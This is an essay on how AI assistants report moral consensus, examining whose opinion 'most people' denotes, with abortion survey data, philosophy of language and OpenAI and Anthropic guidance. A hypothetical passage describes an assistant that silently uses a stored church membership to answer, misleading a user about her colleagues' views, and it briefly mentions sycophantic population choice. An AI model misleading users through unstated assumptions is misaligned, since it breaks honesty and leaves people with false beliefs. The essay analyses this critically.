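# Whose Opinion "Most People" Means When AI Systems Report Moral Consensus

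## What an AI system claims when it reports moral consensus

A consensus report is a statement that most or nearly all people hold a given moral view. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often make such statements when users ask about right and wrong. Suppose a user asks "Is abortion morally wrong?" and the assistant's answer begins "Most people think...". However the sentence ends, the assistant has made a claim about the opinions of some set of people, called the reference population, and the claim is true or false depending on what those people believe. The assistant in this example has not said who they are.

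Abortion is a useful test case because views on it cluster by country, by religion and, to some degree, by profession. The same report of what "most people" think can therefore be true of one group and false of another.

### Opinion, verdict and behavior

"Abortion is morally wrong" is a first-order moral answer, meaning a statement that an act is right or wrong. "Most people think abortion is morally wrong" is a consensus report. Neither follows from the other. Someone who thinks abortion is permissible can accept the report, and someone who thinks it is wrong can believe that few people agree. A good survey could settle whether the report is true but not whether abortion is wrong. Inferring one statement from the other requires an extra premise, roughly that majority opinion in the population concerned is a guide to moral truth, and how plausible that premise looks depends on who is in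 the population.

In conversation, a report of what people believe is easily confused with a moral judgment. If a user asks whether something is wrong and the assistant replies that "most people think it is wrong," a user who assumes the reply is relevant will tend to hear a soft yes. The assistant has not strictly taken a side, but it may still have moved the user toward one. This is a reason to care about who "most people" are when the assistant doesn't specify, even if the report is true of some group.

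Opinions about what is right also differ from facts about what people do. Many people lie every week and believe that lying is wrong. A woman may have an abortion despite thinking it wrong, or think abortion acceptable without ever considering one herself. Abortion rates count acts, and laws record what a legislature or court decided, sometimes long ago and sometimes against the majority opinion of the time. Neither measures moral opinion, so an assistant that infers "most people accept abortion" from a statute or a medical statistic is reporting law or behavior as if it were opinion. The term "social norms" is ambiguous here, since people use it both for what a group usually does and for what the group approves of.

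### The parts of a complete report

A complete consensus report has four parts: a population, an exact question, a share and a date. In a general form:

*The share of population P giving answer A to question Q at time t exceeds a threshold.*

An AI system that reports moral consensus claims that the share s of a population P giving answer A to question Q at time t exceeds a threshold θ, or s(P, Q, A, t) > θ. "Most people think abortion is wrong" roughly indicates the answer and hints at the threshold, but the listener has to guess the population, the question and the time.

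There are four serious candidates for P, the group that "most people" refers to. The first is the world's adults, each counted once, and more than half of them make a global majority. The second is a national public, meaning the adult population of one country as sampled by a representative survey. The third is moral philosophers, a much smaller group with a professional claim to have thought about the question. The fourth is the user's own community, which may be religious, regional, political or professional. Speakers rarely specify which group they mean, because context usually narrows it.

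The choice of question, Q, matters more than it seems to. "Is abortion morally wrong?" and "Should abortion be illegal?" are different questions, since many people think some acts are wrong but should still be legal. The word "abortion" covers early and late pregnancies and many different reasons, so a respondent given only that word has to imagine a case. The list of permitted answers also affects the result. Suppose 100 people can answer only yes or no to a moral question, and 55 say yes. If "it depends" is then added and 20 people from each side choose it, the count becomes 35 yes, 25 no and 40 "it depends", so no answer has a majority even though nobody has changed their mind.

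People who decline to answer cause a similar problem. If 48 of 100 people say yes, 40 say no and 12 don't answer, then "most people" said yes only if the 12 are left out, which raises the share saying yes from 48% to nearly 55%.

Assistants can most easily omit the date of a moral consensus, because a language model learns from text written before some cutoff. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves an answer that follows a web search and opens with the date the estimate applies to. It faults an answer that relies on a 2022 census, because the figure is probably out of date. Moral opinion can change faster than population, so a report about it needs a date at least as much.

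With all four parts, the answer in the example would read something like this: "In a survey of adults in Brazil last year, x percent chose 'morally wrong' when the interviewer asked whether abortion is morally acceptable or morally wrong." A user can check this answer, though it is clumsier than "most people think".

### Consensus and bare majority

A claim of moral consensus also implies a threshold for how many people must agree. "Most" ordinarily requires more than half. "Consensus" suggests a good deal more, but people use the word for both a 51% majority and 95% agreement, even though up to 49% may disagree in the first case and at most 5% in the second.

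If a question has two possible answers and 51% of a large population hold one of them, the chance that two people drawn at random agree is 0.51² + 0.49², or almost exactly one half. If 95% hold it, the chance is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%. Listeners tend to take "consensus" to mean that a person can safely assume the next stranger they meet shares their opinion, which is true only in the second population.

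Sampling error also matters more when the majority is narrow. A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points when the result is 51%, so such a survey cannot establish that a majority exists. When the result is 95%, the margin is under one and a half points, which is too small to cast doubt on the majority.

The threshold also affects how much a wrong guess about P matters. Suppose a share s of the whole population holds a view, and a subgroup makes up a fraction w of that population. Even if every dissenter belongs to the subgroup, at least 1 − (1 − s)/w of its members hold the view, which is a majority whenever w is greater than 2(1 − s). With s at 95%, every subgroup larger than a tenth of the population must also have a majority that holds the view. With s at 51%, this is guaranteed only for subgroups larger than 98% of the population.

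If 95% of the world's adults condemned some act, an assistant could say "most people" condemn it without specifying which large population it meant and still be right, though a small country or a single church might disagree. When opinion divides more evenly, as it does on abortion in many places, a claim about "most people" may be true of the world and false of the user's country, or the reverse, so an assistant most needs to name the population on contested questions.

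### What the developers ask for

Developers' own documents partly explain why assistants answer moral questions with reports of opinion. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant not to take sides on most moral or ethical questions. The assistant should instead describe the background, such as what the law says, which social norms apply and how "varying cultural perspectives" differ. The company's example is whether euthanasia should be legal. An assistant under that instruction cannot answer the abortion question with a plain yes or no, but it still has to say something useful, and it can do that by reporting what people believe.

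This is an inference from the instructions. OpenAI does not tell the assistant to say "most people think", and it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. Its sample answers show another way to comply. The approved reply to a question about affirmative action describes what "proponents" argue and what "critics" believe, without saying how many people hold each position.

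A different sample comes closer to a consensus report, and OpenAI rejects it. The user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and the rejected reply opens by describing adoption as "often considered the better choice" without saying who considers it better. OpenAI objects that the tone is overly moralistic and might alienate people with valid reasons for going to a breeder, but does not mention this omission.

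OpenAI also makes exceptions. It wants the assistant to say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong, which is a first-order answer. It also wants a straightforward reply to questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It does not tell the assistant to count opinions first in either case.

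In its instruction on balance, OpenAI asks the assistant to give the strongest arguments for each position on topics with several perspectives, and to allot attention to the positions in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI does not say in that passage whose acceptance it means. The omission may do little harm on factual questions, where the assistant can rely mostly on evidence. On abortion, evidence bears on medical risk and fetal development but does not by itself settle the moral question, so the assistant has to rely more on acceptance.

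A view might have 70% support in one country and 30% in another of equal size, with everyone else rejecting it. Proportional attention would then give the view 70% of the space if the assistant counts only the first country, 30% if it counts only the second, and half if it counts both. Any of these results could faithfully follow the instruction. The reference to *varying* cultural perspectives suggests that OpenAI wants several populations side by side, but the assistant still needs some way to weight them when it divides its attention.

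There is a sensible case for letting the assistant choose which population "most people" refers to. A question about a coming referendum and a question about the history of ethics call for different groups, and no fixed rule would suit both. But the user needs to know which group the assistant chose. OpenAI's guidance on ambiguous requests already offers a model for this. When asked about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should guess Rochester, New York, say so in the answer, and invite a correction. It could treat "people" the same way by saying "Most adults in the United States think..." and offering to look at another country. Disclosure means saying in the answer which population the report is about and, where it matters, why the assistant chose it.

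The wording quoted here dates from 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of December 2025, mostly about teenage users, and one of 18 August 2026 that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification is relevant to questions that include a claim of consensus, such as "Since nearly everyone agrees abortion is wrong, why is it legal?"

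A larger reorganization of the Model Spec followed on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI kept objectivity among its firmer expectations for the model. Users and developers may explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference just from what it thinks the person wants to hear. This restriction is close to OpenAI's separate rules against sycophancy. OpenAI also added guidance on using context, memory and personalization, all of which can give a model information about who is asking. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the new text with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

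*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment to setting fixed rules. It asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a user wants, reading the request neither too literally nor too liberally. This guidance also applies when a user doesn't specify a population, since working out whom they mean by "people" is a matter of interpretation.

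The constitution also calls for multiple perspectives where moral consensus is lacking. To apply that instruction, Claude has to judge whether a consensus exists, which depends on both the population P and the threshold θ. Suppose 60% of a population give the same answer to a moral question. The instruction applies if consensus requires near unanimity, but not if a bare majority is enough. In a different population the figure might be 40% or 90%, which could change the result again. The choice of population can therefore determine whether the user hears about opposing views, as well as whether a claim about what "most people think" is true.

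## What "most people" refers to when no group is named

When a host says "everyone has left" after a party, she means the guests. Her husband, who is still in the house, understands that she isn't counting him. Context narrows the group that a word such as "everyone" or "most" covers, which linguists and philosophers call domain restriction.

Context can limit who "most people" refers to without limiting the rest of the sentence. The linguist von Fintel (1999) repeats an example from Dag Westerståhl (1984), in which someone calls Sweden a funny place, says that every tennis player looks like Björn Borg, and later adds that "most people really dislike foreign tennis players". Listeners take "most people" to mean most Swedes. Context must be limiting only "people", because if it also limited "players" to Swedes, there would be no foreign players to dislike. Similarly, a Swede who says that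 most people think abortion is wrong wherever it happens could mean that most Swedes hold this view about abortions anywhere in the world.

### How the restriction gets into the sentence

In *On Quantifier Domain Restriction*, Stanley and Szabó (2000) distinguish a descriptive problem from a foundational one. When a driver points at a tyre and says "That is flat", the descriptive problem is to specify what "that" stands for, which is the tyre. The foundational problem is to explain why it stands for the tyre, presumably because the driver is pointing at it. Their paper is about the descriptive problem.

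When a chatbot says what "most people" think, it mainly raises the foundational problem, because the user needs to know which people the report counts. The descriptive accounts also matter, because they disagree about whether a report about a group the user didn't expect is false or only misleading.

In Stanley and Szabó's running example, Lisa has bought bottles for Max, who wants to fill them with home-made beer. Max asks whether he needs to empty them first, and Lisa replies, "Every bottle is empty." How does she get across that every bottle she just bought is empty?

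Perhaps her sentence contains the words "I just bought" but she doesn't pronounce them, as a speaker leaves out "plays chess on Sundays" in "Sam plays chess on Sundays. Max does too." Stanley and Szabó reject this idea, and it doesn't explain "most people" well. The missing words could be "in this country", "who vote here" or "I know". These pick out different groups, and nothing in the sentence settles which phrase the speaker left out.

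Stanley and Szabó's own account relies on a hidden variable. The noun "bottle" comes with an unpronounced slot, which context fills with a set of things, not with words. They compare this to "tall", since "John is tall" may be true if he is compared with his colleagues and false if the comparison also includes professional basketball players. "Most people think abortion is wrong" then amounts to "most people in F think abortion is wrong", where context supplies F. In *Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000), Stanley and Szabó hold that nouns always occur with such a slot, so it is there even if nobody has thought about what goes in it.

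The philosopher Kent Bach holds that the restriction is not part of what the sentence literally says. In an example of his that Stanley and Szabó discuss, a mother tells a child who is crying over a small cut, "You are not going to die." This is literally false, since the child will die one day, but the child understands that the cut won't kill her. If the bottles example is treated the same way, Lisa has literally claimed that every bottle in the universe is empty, which is absurd. Max notices this, assumes that she isn't trying to tell him something false, and looks for a similar claim that she could reasonably have meant.

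François Recanati also thinks that context can add something no word in the sentence stands for, but he counts the addition as part of what the speaker said. In John Perry's standard example, someone who says "It's raining" is talking about a particular place without mentioning one. Stanley objects in *Context and Logical Form* (2000) that other words in the sentence could not control the addition if no part of the sentence stood for it. In "Every government has a policy that most people dislike", the phrase "every government" seems to control which people are meant, since they change from one government to the next. This suggests that an unspoken part of the sentence stands for those people.

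The dispute is still open. Ruffino (2009), in *Context and Quantifier Domain*, finds Stanley and Szabó's arguments for their view and against its rivals inconclusive. Von Fintel suspects that theories that include the restriction in the sentence and theories that don't are equivalent in meaning, so that only arguments about syntax could decide between them.

The accounts differ on whether some consensus reports are true. Suppose a speaker says "Most people think abortion is wrong" with one country in mind, and most adults in that country think so but most adults in the world do not. If context supplies the country, he has said something true according to Stanley and Szabó and according to Recanati. According to Bach, he has said something false but conveyed something true.

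Bach's approach also has a difficulty with "most people" that it doesn't have with bottles. Max looks for a narrower claim because the literal one is absurd, but a hearer would have to know a good deal about world opinion to doubt that "most people in the world think abortion is wrong." So the hearer may have no reason to look for a narrower meaning and may believe the literal one.

### Intention and the reasonable hearer

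Suppose the host's cousins are still in the kitchen, but she meant only that everyone from her office had left. Her statement is true if her intention determines the group, but false if the group is whichever one a reasonable listener would take her to mean.

Letting the speaker's intention alone settle which group "most people" refers to seems too lenient, because anyone contradicted by a survey could say "I meant the people I know." But what a reasonable listener would understand depends on the information that listener has. One can require both that the speaker intends a group and that an attentive listener could work out which one. King, in *Kent Bach on Speaker Intentions and Context*, complains that philosophers have said little about how most context-sensitive words get their values, beyond vague references to speakers' intentions.

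Philosophers also disagree about what the shared background consists of, and Stanley and Szabó mention several views. Robert Stalnaker takes it to be whatever the speaker supposes both sides accept, others require that everyone in the conversation really does share it, and Christopher Gauker lets it include things that none of them has in mind. These views give nearly the same result for two old friends, but they differ when one side has a stored file about the other.

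### The same sentence from a friend, a newspaper and a chatbot

A woman might tell a friend over lunch that "most people think abortion is wrong". On the hidden-variable account, F is probably the people of the town or country where they live. On Bach's account, she has literally made a claim about humanity, but her friend knows she has no evidence about world opinion, so he takes her to mean a more local group. He will usually identify the group she intends, and if he isn't sure, he can ask whether she means the people at her church.

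When a national newspaper writes "most people" without naming a group, readers can't ask which people it means. The writers' intentions don't help much, because the reporter, editor and headline writer may have had different groups in mind, or none. But any reader, including one abroad, can see from the masthead which country the paper serves, so a reasonable reader takes "most people" to mean that country's public. The hidden-variable account fills in the same group, and on Bach's account readers arrive at it because national papers mostly report national polls.

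Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence for users in Lagos, Oslo and São Paulo. On the hidden-variable account, the sentence has a slot for a group, but there is no evident way to fill it. The chatbot shares no town, church or readership with these users. The population of the developer's home country is a poor candidate, and so are speakers of the conversation's language, since people in many countries write to chatbots in English.

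Bach's account no longer gives "most people" a local reading when the speaker is an AI model. The companion at lunch could rule out a claim about the whole world because he knew how little evidence his friend had. A user can't rule it out for a model trained on text from all over the world, since the model might well have learned something about world opinion. The user may then take "most people" to mean most of humanity, or may still take it, out of habit, to mean most people where they live.

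The model's intention doesn't settle which group "most people" refers to either. Philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions at all, and even if some state inside the model corresponded to a particular group, the user couldn't inspect it. If the phrase instead refers to whichever group a reasonable hearer would assume, the group varies with the kind of user, so the same sentence could be true for a user in Lagos and false for one in Oslo.

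People talking to a friend also have a fair idea of what the friend knows about them, but chatbot users often don't know what information the chatbot has about them. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of messages that the company or a developer has placed in the conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the user may not know which parts are still available to it. The assistant lacks information too, since it cannot determine whether software that developers build on OpenAI's models has a user separate from the developer.

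Suppose a user mentioned her church to a chatbot in March and has forgotten doing so by October. If the chatbot uses that fact to decide who "people" are, it relies on background that only it has. Even a careful reader in her position couldn't work out which group it meant.

A sentence about "most people" that names no group may make no definite claim. Stanley holds that a linguistic speech act must have a determinate content. A thirsty man who says "Water" to a vendor might mean that he wants water or that the vendor should give him some. Nothing settles which, so Stanley denies that the man has made an assertion. By that standard, a chatbot that says "most people" hasn't made an assertion either if nothing settles which group the phrase refers to.

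This seems too strict, and Stanley himself allows for vague words. On some theories, a sentence with a vague word expresses a set of propositions that differ only in one precise detail. "Most people think abortion is wrong" could then express one claim for each candidate population, and it would be natural to call the report true only if all of those claims are. A view that 95% of the world holds would probably pass this test, at least if the candidate populations are large, but the test is hard to meet on abortion.

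### What a hearer infers from an unqualified report

Users who hear "most people" form a belief about some group without stopping to consider any of this. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that they are trying to cooperate. He grouped the rules of cooperation under four headings: quantity (giving as much information as the exchange needs), quality (saying only what one believes and has evidence for), relation (being relevant), and manner (being clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity). An implicature is what a listener infers from these assumptions beyond what the speaker said.

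A hearer draws several inferences from an unqualified "most people," one from each of Grice's conversational maxims. From the maxim of quality, she assumes that the speaker has evidence, probably a survey. From quantity, she assumes that nothing important is missing, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it if the figure covered only lawyers or only Baptists. From manner, she assumes that one reading is obvious enough to need no label. From relation, she assumes that the group is relevant to what she wants to find out.

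Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose 40% of adults in a country think abortion is wrong, compared with 75% of the members of one church there and 55% of adults worldwide. A member of the church wants to know how her colleagues would react if she talked about abortion at work, so she asks an assistant whether most people think it is wrong. The assistant has her church membership stored in its memory and answers, "Yes, most people think abortion is wrong."

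The answer is true of her church and also of the world. But she asked because of her colleagues, so she assumes the answer is relevant to them and takes it as a claim about the people around her. If her colleagues resemble the country at large, six in ten of them disagree with the view she now expects them to hold, and the assistant has led her to a false belief with a report that is true of the group it counted.

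Three words would have prevented this. Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, and "most people *in your church*" does so here.

OpenAI treats some omissions as lies. By default, the assistant should not deliberately withhold information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". In the colleague case, knowing which group "most people" refers to would change the user's understanding in this way. The assistant breaks the rule only if it withholds the group deliberately, which is hard to judge when a model fills in a group by habit, but the user makes the same mistake either way.

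### Four ways to handle the ambiguity

When a request is unclear, OpenAI lets the assistant ask a question, state its assumptions, answer from an informed guess, suggest what further information would help, or combine these. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience to the user of being asked. For "most people", it has four practical choices, which can be compared using the church member's question.

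**Pick silently.** "Yes, most people think abortion is wrong." This is the shortest answer and the easiest to read, and it does no harm when the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, the user has no way of finding out, because the same words would have appeared if the assistant had counted the world's adults. She can't correct an assumption that she can't see. (When the chosen group is also the one most likely to agree with her, there is a separate question about sycophancy.)

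The system can choose a group and say which one it chose. For example, it might answer, "No. In your country about 40 percent of adults think abortion is wrong. I've assumed you meant the country you're writing from, but I can answer for another group if you had one in mind." The note makes the answer longer, and a user who reads many such notes may start skipping them. Many people will also accept the system's choice without considering other groups. But the note makes a wrong guess much less harmful, because the user can see that the statement, though true, is about a group she wasn't asking about.

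OpenAI ranks answers to uncertain questions in this order, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. If a model guesses which population "most people" refers to without saying so, its answer will be either confidently right or confidently wrong. Naming the group ranks slightly below a confident right answer but avoids a confident wrong one.

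The system can ask whether the user wants to know the views of adults in her country, people worldwide, or a community she belongs to. This avoids making a false claim, but she waits for a reply that tells her nothing about abortion. The question may also puzzle her if she hadn't noticed that "most people" needed a group. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and that stating an assumption may work better. In an automated product, there may be nobody to reply.

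An assistant can also report figures for several populations, as in "It depends on whom you count. About 40 percent of adults in your country think abortion is wrong, compared with about 55 percent of adults worldwide and 75 percent of members of your church." This is the most informative answer, but it shows the user that the assistant has remembered her church, which she may not welcome. It also requires survey data for all three populations, ideally from similar years and with similar wording, and often one of the figures doesn't exist. The assistant still has to choose which populations to include, and a user who wants reassurance can pick the number she likes and ignore the other two.

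The best option depends on the question. Naming one group is usually enough when that group is by far the most likely, as in a question about an upcoming national referendum. When a view has majority support in some of the likely groups but not in others, as it does here, reporting only one group hides that difference, which is the most useful thing the assistant could tell the user. Asking which group the user means makes sense when the choice depends on something only the user knows, such as why she wants the figure. If all the plausible groups agree, the assistant can say so: "Most people think this is wrong, both in your country and worldwide."

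### Rochester and the Giants

An example in the October 2025 Model Spec shows how OpenAI handles the same choice on an easier subject. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should guess that they mean Rochester, New York, and say so. OpenAI rejects a reply that only asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota.

In the other example, a user asks who is on the roster of the giants. OpenAI approves of asking which team the user means, because the name could refer to the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri baseball team in Japan. It also approves of giving the San Francisco roster without asking if the assistant's memory shows that the user is a fan. Without that memory, OpenAI counts giving the San Francisco roster as a violation, with the comment "Guessing without any context". OpenAI's label for the example also allows a comprehensive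 answer, which would presumably cover all three teams.

The approved and rejected San Francisco replies are nearly identical, so OpenAI is objecting to the lack of grounds for the guess. Applied to moral opinion, this would suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's church may take "most people" to mean the members of that church. The analogy is weaker than it looks, and OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion.

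Both San Francisco replies name the team. Even without the name, a fan of the New York football team would see a list of pitchers and know the answer was about the wrong team. Similarly, a user in Minnesota will notice that none of the colleges is nearby. In both cases, the user can see what the system guessed and correct it in her next message. But a user who reads "Most people think abortion is wrong" can't tell from the sentence whether it describes her own population or another.

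A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that the guess is wrong and *v* the chance that the user can tell from the answer. Let *r* be the cost of one correcting exchange, *h* the harm of a wrong answer that nobody notices, and *d* the cost of reading an extra phrase that names the group. On average, a silent guess costs *q*[*vr* + (1 − *v*)*h*]. A stated guess costs *d* + *qr*, if the user always reads the phrase. Stating the guess is therefore better whenever

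*d* < *q*(1 − *v*)(*h* − *r*).

With a roster, *v* is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to zero and stating the guess gains almost nothing. With moral opinion, *v* is close to 0. Suppose the guess is wrong 30% of the time, and the loss is 1 unit for a correction, 10 for an unnoticed error and 0.1 for the extra phrase. If users catch 95% of wrong rosters, the average loss is about 0.44 for a silent guess and 0.40 for a stated one. If they catch only 10% of wrong populations, the average loss is 2.73 for a silent guess and still 0.40 for a stated one.

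These numbers are invented, and the loss from an unnoticed error about moral opinion could be far less than 10 if the user was only curious. Memory changes only *q*, the chance of a wrong guess. If stored facts about the user lowered it from 30% to 5%, the expected loss would still be about 0.46 for the silent guess and 0.15 for the stated one. Remembering the user's church may give the assistant a good reason to count its members, but it should still tell her that it counted them.

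## Counting a majority of the world or of a nation

Even when an assistant names the group it is counting, it needs survey data from that group. For moral questions, most of the usable figures come from three survey programmes. The World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center interview people in many countries, and Gallup interviews Americans every year. All three ask about abortion, but their questions differ.

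### The surveys and their wording

The World Values Survey is an academic project that began in 1981. According to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, its seventh wave produced 97,220 interviews in 66 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022, and merging it with the related European Values Study raises the coverage to 92. National teams sample the adult population. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2020) Cross-National Data-Set* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, 2020) gives 1,200 as the standard "effective" sample size, which is adjusted for interviews clustered in the same places. The survey's rules require only 1,500 in the largest countries, such as China and the United States.

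The interviewer shows a card numbered from 1 (never) to 10 (always) and asks whether each of several actions can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". The respondent picks a number for each action and doesn't have to call any of them wrong.

Pew asks people more directly whether they "personally believe" that an act is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026). The American version says "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". Pew has run two large waves. The 2013 wave asked 40,117 people in 40 countries about eight issues, according to Sterbenz, *These Charts Show How The World Feels About 8 Moral Issues*. The 2025 wave covered nine behaviors in 25 countries. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews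 with 28,333 adults outside the United States and on two American samples of 3,605 and 8,937.

Gallup has asked Americans about a list of behaviors every May since 2001. For the latest round, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,001 adults and asked about 750 of them about each of 20 items, which gives a margin of error of ±5 percentage points. The question begins "Regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal" and offers two answers, morally acceptable and morally wrong. Interviewers record "depends on the situation" or "not a moral issue" only if the respondent volunteers it.

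### Abortion, affairs and homosexuality

The 2025 Pew wave offers the best recent comparison between countries. The table uses figures from Evans and colleagues to show the percentage of adults in ten of the 25 countries who called each act morally unacceptable.

| Country | Having an abortion | Married people having an affair | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 77 | 5 |
| France | 11 | 53 | 12 |
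| Germany | 15 | 55 | 5 |
| Japan | 18 | 65 | 21 |
| United States | 47 | 90 | 39 |
| Turkey | 51 | 92 | 80 |
| India | 67 | 77 | 59 |
| Brazil | 73 | 77 | 28 |
| Nigeria | 86 | 83 | 96 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 92 | 93 |

The share of adults who call abortion unacceptable ranges from 5% in Sweden to 93% in Indonesia, and it is a majority in nine of the 25 countries. The countries come closest to agreement on affairs, which at least half of adults in every country condemn, even in France and Germany. The 2013 wave was similar. Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?* found that France, at 47%, was the only one of 40 countries where fewer than half condemned affairs.

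Homosexuality divides countries most sharply. Five percent of Germans and Swedes call it unacceptable, compared with 96% of Nigerians. One also cannot predict a country's answer on one issue from its answer on another. Brazilians are far more likely than Turks to condemn abortion but far less likely to condemn homosexuality, so an assistant would predict a country's views poorly from only a label such as "religious" or "conservative".

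The World Values Survey also finds that views of abortion differ widely between countries. The following percentages are unweighted and come from the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) entry for Egypt, 67% of respondents chose "never justifiable", compared with 11% in the entry for Australia and 8% in the entry for Czechia.

In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 49% of Americans said abortion was morally acceptable and 41% said it was morally wrong. An assistant that says "most Americans think abortion is morally acceptable" is reporting a plurality as a majority, and one that says most Americans think it is morally wrong is even less accurate.

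### Adding up countries

Suppose three hypothetical countries have populations of 1.4 billion, 300 million and 10 million, and that 70%, 40% and 20% of their people, respectively, call some act wrong. What share of "people" calls it wrong?

The mean of the three countries' shares is (70 + 40 + 20)/3, or about 43%. The median, or middle figure, is 40%. Counting people instead requires multiplying each country's share by its population, which gives 980 million people who call the act wrong in the first country, 120 million in the second and 2 million in the third. Together they are 1,102 million out of 1,710 million people, or 64%. "Most people think this is wrong" is therefore true if we count people, but false if we use the mean or median of the countries.

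A global majority requires the third method. Surveys rarely publish such a figure; Pew, for example, gives medians across countries. Pooling all the respondents doesn't produce one either, because sample sizes hardly follow population. According to IHSN, the World Values Survey interviewed 1,004 people in Andorra, a country of some 80,000. In the invented example, pooling 1,000 interviews per country would give 1,300 people out of 3,000 who call the act wrong, or 43%, the same as the plain mean.

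The real figures show much the same pattern. The next table combines the 25 national results from Evans and colleagues using each method. The last row is a rough calculation, not a Pew result. It uses total populations of about 1.46 billion for India, 347 million for the United States, 286 million for Indonesia and so on. Counting only adults would shift the result by a point or two.

| Method | Abortion | Affairs | Homosexuality |
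|---|---|---|---|
| Median of countries | 32% | 77% | 28% |
| Mean of countries | 41% | 75% | 35% |
| Persons, by population | about 60% | about 78% | about 52% |

The counting method hardly matters for affairs, because at least 53% of adults in every country find them unacceptable, so any weighted average of the national shares is also at least 53%. For abortion, the shares range from 5% to 93%, so the weights determine whether the average is above or below half. When countries are weighted by population, a clear majority of adults in these countries finds abortion unacceptable, but in the median country fewer than a third do. For homosexuality, the population-weighted share is too close to half to tell whether a majority finds it unacceptable.

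Journalists easily mistake a median for a majority. WORLD's *Vital Signs* reported the 2013 results on abortion under a headline about a "worldwide majority" that says it is "unacceptable". The headline relied on a median of 56%, which means that in about half of the 40 countries at least 56% of adults found abortion unacceptable. Most of the world's adults may have agreed, but a median can't establish that. WORLD also reported that 56% found abortion unacceptable, 15% found it acceptable and "the rest" called it not a moral issue. The last group's share can't be found by subtraction, because medians for different answers can come from different countries and needn't add up to 100%. Even within the United States, only 89% of respondents gave one of the three answers that year.

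Comparing medians over time is risky too. The median share of people who object to abortion was 56% in 2013 and 32% in 2025, but most of the difference could come from the list of countries. Pew surveyed only 22 countries both times, and the 2025 list omits Pakistan and Ghana and includes many European countries where few people object to abortion. The American figure barely changed, from 49% to 47%.

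### Countries nobody asked

Pew's 2025 wave covered 25 countries, but not China, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Egypt or Russia. Those 25 countries have about 3.6 billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, so more than half of humanity lives in countries the wave didn't cover.

Adding China, which was not surveyed, would by itself eliminate the majority against abortion if fewer than about a quarter of Chinese people called it unacceptable. If one assumes nothing about the unsurveyed countries, the share of the world's people who call abortion unacceptable could be anywhere between 26% and 82%. Nobody would expect either extreme, and older surveys narrow the range, but "most people in the world think abortion is wrong" remains an extrapolation. In the invented example, failing to survey the largest country would lower the share of persons from 64% to 39%.

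The same gap matters less for a report about affairs. The two Pew waves together cover 43 countries on several continents, and at least half of adults in each country condemned affairs in its most recent survey. The global majority could go the other way only if the unsurveyed countries differed from all of these.

### Turning answers into "wrong"

Pew and Gallup surveyed Americans about abortion in the spring of 2025. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that in Pew's survey, 47% called abortion morally wrong, 21% called it morally acceptable, and 31% said it was not a moral issue. Two months later, Gallup found that 40% called it morally wrong and 49% called it morally acceptable, more than double the share who called it acceptable in Pew's survey.

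Pew offers "not a moral issue" as an answer and nearly a third of Americans choose it, but when Gallup leaves it off the list, fewer than 1% volunteer it. Presumably most people who would choose that option say "acceptable" to Gallup instead. The missing option is the obvious explanation for the gap between the polls, since opinion didn't change that much in two months. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Pew's respondents mostly answered online and Gallup's by telephone.

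The answer "not a moral issue" is less clear. One person who gives it may think abortion raises no moral question at all, while another may have doubts about it but regard it as a medical or private matter that others shouldn't judge. Pew adds this group to those who say "acceptable" and reports that 52% of Americans don't consider abortion morally wrong. With a margin of error of 1.9 points, that is a narrow majority. It supports the statement "a slight majority of Americans do not call abortion morally wrong", but not "most Americans think abortion is morally acceptable", because only 21% called it acceptable.

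When Pew asked about the morality of abortion, 26% of respondents in Israel and 20% in Poland said it depends on the situation instead of giving a single answer. Pew's topline shows no majority for any answer in either country. In Poland, 32% said abortion was unacceptable, 30% said it was acceptable and 14% said it was not a moral issue. Pew did not record "depends" in Australia or the United States, so figures from the same survey are not quite comparable across countries.

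The World Values Survey avoids forcing a yes or no, but anyone who wants to say "most people" must then cut the scale somewhere. In the fifth wave, from 2005 to 2009, IHSN lists 76,091 respondents who placed abortion on the scale. Of these, 46% chose 1, "never justifiable". If every answer from 1 to 4 counts as disapproval, the share is 64%. A 5 looks like the middle, though on a scale from 1 to 10 it lies slightly on the disapproving side, and including it raises the share to 76%. The same respondents therefore supply a minority, a majority or a landslide. (IHSN itself warns that these counts are not statistics about any population.)

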